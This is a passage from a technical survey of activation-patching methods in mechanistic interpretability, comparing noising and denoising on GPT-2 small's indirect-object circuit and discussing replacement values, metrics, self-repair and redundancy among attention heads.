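| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 (3) | −0.443 | +0.378 (10) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
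| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Noising under-ranks the heads that write the answer. L9H9 drops from first under denoising to twelfth under noising. L9H6 drops from second in the whole model to third from last, because corrupting its output in the clean run improves the model's performance. Four backup heads that behave much like name movers fall from ranks between 4 and 12 to between 15 and 128. Their effects shrink in the clean run either because other heads already supply the answer or because later heads offset the change, and the size of INT doesn't distinguish these two causes.

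Denoising gives too low a rank to the heads that determine which name to write. The circuit has 26 heads, and noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26. Denoising ranks only one of those nine in the top 26, L5H5 at 19th. It also ranks the S-inhibition head L8H6 133rd, although noising ranks that head first in the model.

This failure occurs because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name and does not contain "Mary". Without a repeated name, the components that detect repetition have nothing to detect. An S-inhibition head's clean output can redirect the name movers' attention, but they can only copy a name that is in the prompt. L9H9 avoids the problem because its own clean output already carries "Mary".

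Choosing closer prompts to get rid of the interaction can also keep the experiment from detecting some heads. When the prompts differ only in that the two names are swapped, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree, but noising leaves all four induction heads, including L5H5, out of the top 26. The likely reason is that the swapped prompt still repeats a name in the same place, so heads whose output depends on the position of the repeat have almost the same output on both prompts, and patching them changes almost nothing. If so, the measures agree because the experiment no longer varies what these heads respond to.

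### Necessity and sufficiency

Before this analysis, the standard account of the difference came from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), who used AND and OR circuits to warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric. On their reading, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behavior, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats this reading, and Joshi and colleagues recommend running both tests because a sufficient component may have substitutes.

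Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words as necessary, but denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient. Restoring the head's clean output is not enough because "Peace" is still missing, whereas the neuron's clean output already contains the result of everything that came before it. A component can therefore count as sufficient even though its clean output depends on earlier components. This is one reason why denoising favours the late name movers in layers 9 and 10, while the heads that noising ranks highest are in layers 5 to 8.

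The account is exactly right for circuits like these, where each part either works or doesn't and the output is all or nothing. It also fits redundancy well. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that if several components each carry enough of a signal to flip a decision, patching any one of them can flip it, but removing any one does not.

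Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the account into a method for sorting the connections in a circuit. They searched for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. Connections that only noising found count as AND, those that only denoising found count as OR, and those that both found count as additive. They then checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component:

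- For AND, removing one did about as much damage as removing two.
- For OR, removing one did little.
- For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

The OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of substitutes. The method mislabels some additive connections as AND if the noising search returns many more connections than the denoising search, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about the same size.

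Real effects also come in degrees and can be negative, so the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" don't fully describe them. For example, the model does better in the clean run when L9H6's output is corrupted, and calling the head "unnecessary" would leave out this harm. The sign of INT is also less informative than the AND/OR picture suggests. INT is positive for the S-inhibition heads, which resemble an AND gate because they help only when the rest of the network is clean. It is also positive for the negative name movers, which don't resemble an AND gate but do less harm when the rest of the network is clean.

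Researchers can keep the two tests without forcing a yes or no out of them. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each component a sufficiency score and a necessity score, on a scale where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run. (A low necessity score means that the component is more necessary, because corrupting it brings the output closer to the corrupted run.) For a single pair of prompts, the definitions above imply that

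$$\text{Suff} + \text{Nec} = 1 - \frac{\text{INT}}{Y(a) - Y(a')}.$$

The scores add up to 1 only if there is no interaction. Both are 0 for the AND network and 1 for the OR network. A study that reports both scores therefore also reveals the interaction as a share of the total effect.

### A bias or a finding?

Someone who wants to describe what a component does by itself has reason to treat INT as a bias, because it mixes the interaction into noising's measurement of the component's own effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description would have to explain and control for interactions, but they point out that the only methods guaranteed to do so would search through combinations of components, which is infeasible in a large model. Denoising doesn't provide a corrected ranking either, since it drops most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

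They propose measuring the interaction and using it, following *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which made the same case to medical researchers. In one of its examples, acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is interaction. In another example, radiation permanently damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so the effect is purely indirect. A doctor who discarded the interaction would lose the evidence that stopping the reflux can still help.

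This seems the better view of networks too, because "bias" implies that there is one true effect that noising gets wrong. Each procedure measures its own estimand exactly, and which one matters depends on the purpose. A researcher needs the noising effect to predict what will happen if a component fails while the model is working normally, and the denoising effect to learn what a component's output can bring about on its own. Finding every component that takes part in a behavior requires both.

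INT has limits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could match its sign to the roles of the IOI heads because earlier researchers had already identified those roles, partly by removing heads in groups. If a model spreads a function across many components, INT would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

INT also does not show where in the network an interaction arises. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) reports a similar four-way comparison on pairs of IOI heads, each with an S-inhibition head and a name mover. The experiment set the outputs of both heads directly, so the S-inhibition head could not influence what the name mover wrote. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because a comparison with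 heads outside the circuit was inconclusive. If it holds, the later layers come close to just adding the two outputs, and much of the large interaction of heads like L8H6 probably arises earlier, when those heads steer the name movers' attention.

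## How the replacement value and the metric change the answer

The choice of replacement value and metric can also determine which components look important. The noising and denoising experiments on GPT-2 small replaced a head's output with its output on another prompt and scored the result by the logit difference. A researcher could instead replace the head's output with zeros, or count how often the model chooses the right name.

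### What to put in a component's place

Researchers commonly use five kinds of replacement.

| Replacement | What goes in | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A list of zeros | What happens if the component adds nothing to the residual stream? | Zero need not be neutral, and the component may never output anything close to it |
| Mean | The component's average output over a reference set of prompts | What depends on the way its output varies within that set? | Perhaps no prompt produces the average, and the result depends on the reference set |
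| Gaussian noise | Random numbers, added to the codes of the key words before the network runs | Which clean activations bring the answer back once the key words are garbled? | The network never met such inputs in training, so its other parts may stop working normally |
| Another prompt's value | The component's output on a random prompt, or on one that matches the original almost word for word | What depends on the difference between the two prompts? | Whatever the prompts share stays hidden, and the new value brings in information about the other prompt |
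| Optimised constant | The single fixed value that keeps the model's outputs closest to normal | How well could the model do without this component's information about the prompt? | The constant can supply what all the task's prompts have in common, and nothing forces it to be a natural value |

Replacing a component's output with a value it never normally takes can mislead. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and the later layers square it, so the result is always 1. Swapping in the value from another prompt correctly changes nothing. But the component's mean output is 0, so mean ablation and zero ablation both change the result to 0, which never happens on an ordinary prompt. A researcher might conclude that the model uses the sign, when it only needs an output of normal size.

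*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or enter a state that never occurred in training. In the squaring example, all the damage comes from spoofing.

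To keep spoofing to a minimum, they proposed optimal ablation, which sets the component to the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the model's ordinary output on prompt $X$, $\mathcal{M}(X, a)$ is its output when the component is set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$, the least damaging constant. A random replacement can't do better because its expected damage is an average over the constants it might pick. All these replacements delete everything the component carried about the prompt, so any damage beyond that of $a^*$ comes from spoofing.

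On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as substituting a value from a random prompt. By this measure, most of the damage from those three methods was spoofing. Much less of the damage was spoofing when the values came from matched prompts, since optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as that method.

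Li and Janson call their method the unique answer to how well the model could have done without the component, and their proof supports this. But someone who plans to delete a head needs to know the effect of replacing its output with zeros instead, because the later layers will receive zeros. The best constant for IOI prompts might also encode that the next word is a name, in which case a head that normally supplies this fact would look unimportant.

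### Two corruptions, two sets of components

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues argued that language models recall facts in the MLPs of their early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They took prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and tested which MLP outputs from the noise-free run would bring back the answer "Paris".

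Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighboring MLPs at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one ("The Colosseum is in"), the peak no longer stood out. For every number of layers they tried restoring together, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did.

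One experiment on the IOI task corrupted only the second "John", either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. A head counted as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When effects were measured by the probability of the correct name, swapping the name detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate token heads. Adding noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head. It also made head L0H10 look harmful, although this head normally helps the model detect the repeated name.

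Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the network's normal workings, and they checked for this in the name mover heads. On ordinary prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the indirect object. After a swap, their attention follows the same pattern with the two names' roles exchanged, but after noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovers the full logit difference in the swapped prompts but only about half of it in the noisy ones.

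They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that noise generally inflates results, since swapping words gave sharper peaks than noise on some arithmetic tasks. They recommend swapping words whenever a suitable second prompt exists.

Researchers who use a swap must still choose which words to change. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead of the third, almost every version of the method found all three name movers. Changing the third name alters which name is the right answer, while changing the first two alters the names available to copy. The two experiments trace different information through the network, so their different results don't indicate a malfunction.

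### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually replace everything outside it and measure the percentage of the logit difference that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues used means as the replacement values and got 87% for their IOI circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the method and got scores for the same circuit ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Using one corrupted prompt's values instead of means lowered the score. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, as did computing the means over more prompts.

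The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose that on two prompts the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look good even when the circuit does not match the model on many prompts.

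They also showed that two replacement values can define two different correct circuits. One of their test networks, compiled from a program with Tracr, computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt of a given length. Substituting a value from another prompt leaves this information intact, so the circuit does not need the connection, but substituting zeros destroys the information, so the circuit does need it. Earlier researchers had graded three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used values from other prompts, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three were perfect when graded against the circuit that matches their own replacement value.

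The same sensitivity appears in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used values from corrupted prompts to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. When the experimenters switched to mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had zero accuracy, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92%. The effect seems to grow with the number of connections replaced.

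Whether a small effect appears can depend entirely on the replacement value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether five Pythia models copy rare and common words with different circuits. The experimenters took connections found only in the circuits for one range of word frequencies, added them to a shared core, and measured the gain in accuracy. When the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, the gain was larger for words in that range by 0.016 to 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant advantage in every model. When the replacement values were means, the advantage was not significant in any model. When they were zeros, it was at most 0.012 and changed sign in two models. The test with means is more informative than the test with zeros, because zeros reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, where no method could show much of an advantage.

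The choice of replacement value does not always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that continue the pattern after seeing addition examples whose answers are all one too high. It replaced the outputs of the heads responsible for the extra one with zeros, with means from ordinary addition, and with values tailored to each prompt. In all three cases, one-too-high answers fell to 0% and ordinary sums rose to 100%. This agreement makes a spoofing artefact unlikely, although scores of 0% and 100% could conceal differences in how far the logits moved.

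### The scale of measurement

The same effect can look large or negligible depending on the metric. Suppose a model is choosing between only two words, and a patch raises $d$, the right word's logit minus the wrong word's, by 2. The probability of the right word is $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

| $d$ before | $d$ after | Probability before | Probability after | Change in points | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
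| −3 | −1 | 4.7% | 26.9% | +22.2 | Wrong both times |
| −1 | 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | +46.2 | Wrong, then right |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 52.5% | 89.1% | +36.6 | Right both times |
| 4.6 | 6.6 | 99.0% | 99.9% | +0.9 | Right both times |

The patch has the same effect on the logits in every row, but it changes the probability about forty times as much near 50% as near 99%. Accuracy changes only in the second row, where the patch moves the right word's logit above the wrong word's. If the logit difference started at −2.5 and patching each of three components added 1, patching any one of them would leave accuracy unchanged, but patching all three would correct the answer.

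Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because the logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but not to a probability.

Using probability as the metric can also hide components that hurt performance. In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the IOI prompts with unrelated ones, which reduced the probability of the original correct answer to about 0.0005. The two negative name movers push that probability down, but it had almost no room to fall, so neither head was detectable. Both were detectable with the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

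The metric can change where a fact seems to be stored. In the factual recall experiment with noise, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of MLPs at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. The last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

The logit difference rises when the right answer's score rises or the wrong answer's score falls. Since a corrupted prompt often makes the model confident in the wrong answer, any patch that simply damages the model can look like a partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two scores separately. The logit difference also doesn't change when a patch raises both names' scores equally, so it can help show how the model chooses between the names but not why it outputs a name at all. Comparing the model's whole output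 distribution, usually by KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), would detect such a change, along with many changes unrelated to the task.

Comparing two logits is not enough for some tasks, such as the greater-than task, which has many right answers. For that task, *Beyond Patching* (2026) sums the probabilities of all later years and subtracts those of the other years. It also reports probability differences where logits are hard to compare across prompts. Reporting both logit and probability measures seems sensible, as long as no one treats a difference between them as a contradiction.

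### Swapping a value and deleting it

Activation patching can also give different results from weight ablation, in which the researcher edits the network's weights so that a component can no longer write certain information. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that the two methods depend on different quantities, even in a network with no curvature and no self-repair.

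The theorem concerns a network that makes a yes-or-no decision by the sign of a sum,

$$s(x) = c(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\, \alpha_i(x),$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is what component $i$ writes on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is its fixed influence on the decision, and $c(x)$ is everything else. Take a prompt $B$ with a negative sum and a prompt $A$ with a positive one. Patching component $i$ from $A$ into $B$ changes the sum by $\beta_i\,(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B))$. Deleting the component on $B$ changes it by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$. Patching thus measures the contrast between two prompts, deletion measures the component's level on one prompt, and neither number limits the other.

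The paper's redundancy example is simplest with two components. Let $c = 0$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, and let each component write 1 on $A$ and −0.5 on $B$.

| Experiment on prompt $B$ | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | No |
| Patch one component from $A$ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Delete one component | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | No |

Each component is therefore sufficient but neither is necessary, as in the OR network. Conversely, a component that writes 3 on both prompts has no effect when patched but shifts the sum by 3 when deleted.

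The difference comes from the value that replaces the original, not from whether the edit is made to weights or activations. The same paper proves that removing a direction from one component's output weights gives exactly the same result as removing it from that component's activation and letting the rest of the network recompute. In small trained transformers, the two procedures agreed to within 0.00001 logits. Either way, deletion is closely related to zero ablation.

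The trained networks also showed the dissociation. Their task was to look up a word's partner in a list, with a marker indicating whether the word was written plainly or in code. In one network, patching the first layer's MLP between the two formats flipped the answer 85% of the time. With the corresponding weights deleted, the network still answered 57% of the relevant prompts correctly.

Researchers can also swap weights between models to test how much of an ability training stored in a component's own weights. Activation patching doesn't isolate this, because a component can score highly by collecting signals from earlier ones, even if its own weights store little of the ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied single components from a model trained to follow instructions into a counterpart without that training, keeping the prompt fixed. The weights that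 helped most were in early layers, and heads in the middle layers gathered and passed on the result.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two patching experiments can disagree because of sampling noise, because an unnatural replacement value produced an artefact, or because they estimate different quantities. A researcher who can rerun the experiments exactly can check for each cause by changing one thing at a time.

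To check for sampling noise, the researcher keeps the method and draws new prompts from the same source. If a disagreement shrinks as the number of prompts grows, it was noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small and found that their standard deviation across prompts was often about half their mean. With 100 independent prompts, the average effect of such a connection would be uncertain by about 5%. Many studies save time by estimating effects from gradients. For one common gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

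Modest errors in the scores can greatly change a circuit, because each connection is either included or left out. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets with replacement 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits for the same task and model shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Some of this instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduced an estimation method that produced circuits at least as stable as the standard method's and about as faithful. It also searched each sentence template separately, because different templates activate different circuits and pooling them makes this real difference look like noise.

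To check for an artefact, the researcher varies the replacement value while keeping the information that the intervention removes as constant as possible. If several natural values give the same answer and zeros or noise give a different one, the unnatural value probably caused the difference. Looking inside the network also helps, as when Zhang and Nanda found the name movers' attention split between two names. A researcher who uses noise can also vary its strength. When Méloux and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, the circuit changed, so a result at one strength may not hold at another. However, natural values can still form unnatural combinations, as in the network with two hidden units.

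A disagreement that survives both checks probably reflects different estimands. Writing out the two quantities and checking whether they predict the gap can confirm this. In the two-component example, the predicted shifts are 1.5 and 0.5, and the gap between noising and denoising is the interaction term. Méloux and colleagues give a case in which more data would not help. On the greater-than task in a Llama model, they found 28 connections using mean values as replacements. Using the corrupted prompt's values instead gave 16, and the reported overlap implies that all 16 were among the 28. When they also took the median effect across prompts instead of the sum, they got 10 connections, only 3 of them among the 28. All three circuits differed from the model's own answers on about a fifth of the prompts. A connection with large effects on only a few prompts can have a large sum and a median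 near zero, so searches using the sum and the median target different quantities.

The peak at layer 16 is harder to explain. Chance is unlikely to account for a difference of two to five times that recurred however many layers Zhang and Nanda restored. The added noise may have disrupted the network, as it did on the IOI task. But noise also removes more information than a swap, because the network still receives the name of a landmark after a swap and may not after strong noise. Li and Janson removed the subject with an optimised constant instead of noise, and the effects of attention layers became more concentrated. The highest effect at the prompt's last token rose from 20.2% to 42.6% of the lost probability, while the average effect around layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. This suggests that noise had made the attention effects look more spread out, but it does not show whether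 noise also distorted the MLP results. A more direct test would replace the landmark with ordinary words that name no place. If the peak came back, the two methods would differ because of the information they remove. If it did not, disruption from the noise would be the more likely cause.

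## What experiments on one component at a time miss

A researcher can choose a natural replacement value and a suitable metric, remove a component that the network uses, and still see no change, because another component does the same job. In philosophy's standard example of this problem, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have been enough to shatter it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to shatter, because the other rock would have shattered it anyway.

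*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that causal experiments on neural networks generally rely on this test, and describes two situations in which it fails. In overdetermination, several causes act at once and each is sufficient, like the two rocks. In preemption, one cause acts and prevents another from having an effect. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed.

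Mueller expects that removing one component at a time will reveal the cause that acted but not its backup. This holds only if the backup can't fully replace that cause. If Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle just as well, removing Suzy's throw doesn't change the outcome either.

Adding an irrelevant component to the OR network shows how completely the test can fail. Let components $P$, $B$ and $N$ each output 1, and let the network's output be $y = P + B - PB$, which is $P$ OR $B$ and does not depend on $N$.

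| Removed (set to 0) | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| $P$ alone | 1 |
| $B$ alone | 1 |
| $N$ alone | 1 |
| $P$ and $N$ | 1 |
| $P$ and $B$ | 0 |

$P$ and $B$ look as irrelevant as $N$ until someone removes both. Gradients don't help, because the derivative of $y$ with respect to $B$ is $1 - P$, which is 0 in the intact network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) proves more generally that a component's activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it alone cannot distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

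Formal theories of causation solve the puzzle by changing more than one thing. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) compares the simple test with a theory by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which considers what would happen with other variables fixed at chosen values. If Billy's throw is blocked, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw.

### Self-repair in language models

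Perfect substitutes may be rare in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component has some visible effect of its own. Preemption, however, was already familiar as self-repair, in which later components change their output to make up for a missing one.

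*The Hydra Effect* measured the importance of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. The direct measure multiplies a layer's output by the final matrix to calculate how much it adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The ablation measure replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts, reruns the later layers and records how far the logit falls. The logit usually fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of their input. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer added more to the answer's logit, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they offset about 70% of the lost contribution.

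The 7-billion-parameter model repairs itself even though its developers trained it without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause of self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text, not only on questions about facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of such text, and found that the network partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers. Because the repair is incomplete, removing one component usually understates its importance without hiding it altogether.

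In the IOI circuit, the repair is nearly complete. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact run, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

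*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to the two negative name movers, which push down a name that the model is about to output. Without the name movers, these heads have less to push down.

Even without redundancy, a component can matter to the network's workings and show no effect on the output. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Similarly, a component may influence a second one that influences the answer, while its own net effect on the answer is close to zero. Mueller found such components in Pythia-70M by measuring effects on the activation of a single unit instead of on the model's answer. An earlier study had found that this unit helps the model continue numbered lists,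 but the study's circuit did not show what produced the unit's activity. Mueller found units earlier in the network that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

### A switch or a counterweight

"Backup" suggests a component that stays idle until another one fails. *The Hydra Effect* used a toy model like this, in which a later component outputs 0 while an earlier one has its normal value and takes over completely when that value changes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later component was already counteracting the earlier one, and that the removal takes away what it was counteracting without switching anything on.

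To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the core's activation gradually. At dose $\lambda = 1$ it had its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ the value it takes for the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ the midpoint. At each dose they measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer. A backup switch would stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the 81 units that the core could influence, they instead found roughly a straight line,

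$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

In 52 of these units, $\gamma$ was negative, so each unit opposed the core in proportion to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

This account can also cover heads that look dormant. Suppose that $\text{own} = 0.3$ and $\gamma = -0.3$. The head then contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.3 once the core's signal is gone, although its response follows the same formula in both cases. If a dormant head works this way, testing a few intermediate doses would reveal that it is a backup, which neither running the intact model nor removing only that head would show.

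The evidence for the law is still narrow, because it comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights pointed to words such as "true" or "wrong". They also note that other smooth curves could fit as well as a line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) partly supports the law with a different experiment. In Pythia-410M, it removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt, one after another. Suppression of the answer fell steadily and had almost vanished by the tenth removal, while the net contribution of the backup heads rose. But blocking only the removed heads' direct input to the backup heads did not increase the backup heads' contribution, so their response must depend on other routes too.

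### Removing heads in groups

Neuroscientists have dealt with redundancy by silencing two regions at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes an experiment on mice that were waiting to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its preparatory activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either side could therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone would not have established this.

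The same comparison in a network needs four runs. Let $Y(\emptyset)$ be the logit difference in the clean run, and let $Y(A)$, $Y(B)$ and $Y(A,B)$ be its values after noising $A$, $B$ or both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction as

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A,B) - Y(\emptyset).$$

The damage from removing both components equals the sum of the separate damages plus xINT. When the output is $A$ AND $B$, removing either does all the damage, the sum counts it twice, and xINT is −1. When the output is $A$ OR $B$, neither removal does any damage alone, and xINT is +1. (These signs are the reverse of those of the single-component INT in the same networks.)

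Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. Removing the S-inhibition head L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and removing the induction head L5H5 lowers it by 1.08, but removing both lowers it by only 1.79, because L8H6 uses information that L5H5 supplies. In the greater-than task, removing the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 separately lowers performance by 0.374 and 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, well above the sum of 0.891, because each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other.

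Researchers do not always use "redundancy" to mean the second pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that removing features of a biology model together had a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects, with ratios of 0.74 for two features and 0.59 for three. But if the features were backups for one another, the combined effect would be larger than the sum. A smaller combined effect fits components that depend on one another, or an effect that is approaching its limit.

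Removing the three name movers together also shows which heads actually compensate for them. In the table, a positive effect means the head helps the model choose the right name.

| Head | Group | Effect with name movers present | Effect with name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | +0.24 |
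| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |

L10H2 behaves as its label suggests. L10H10 has about the same effect with or without the name movers, and so do two other heads that Wang and colleagues described as similar to name movers. Their criterion probably explains the label, because they chose heads with a large enough direct effect after removing the name movers, whether or not that effect had grown. L10H7 changes from the most harmful head in the model to a helpful one when the name movers are removed, so no single number describes its role.

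The same happens on a larger scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the 144 heads into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it, and replaced each group's outputs with those from the corrupted prompt.

| Heads removed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Removing every head does less damage than removing the circuit alone, as it did in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The separate effects add up to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is about −2.52.

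The structure of a transformer helps explain these figures. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, and both prompts end with the same word. When all 144 heads take their corrupted outputs, the last position is therefore in the same state as in the corrupted run, where nothing favours either of the original names. Removing only the circuit gives an even lower logit difference than removing all the heads, so the other 118 heads must then favour the wrong name. Removing those 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already gone. A faithfulness score measures only the first effect.

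### The cost of a complete search

Testing every combination of components would reveal any redundancy, but the number of combinations grows very fast. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which allow 144 single removals, 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. At a million runs per second, testing all $2^{144}$ subsets (about $2 \times 10^{43}$) on one prompt would take about $7 \times 10^{29}$ years. Testing all pairs on 1,000 prompts is feasible for a small model, since it takes only about ten million runs. But if three heads can each do the same job alone, pair tests will miss the redundancy, because removing any two heads leaves the third to do the job.

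Removing every component one at a time is a poor substitute for testing combinations. *FlyHack* (2026) tested each of the 604 connections in a model of the fly's visual system by removing it alone, then kept only the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. The median model needed 320 connections to reproduce its original behavior on at least six of eight video clips. When the other connections were replaced with average values instead of zeros, a search often found sets of only four or five that seemed to be enough. But most of those sets contained no path from the light receptors to the output, and information about the clip was leaking in through the averages.

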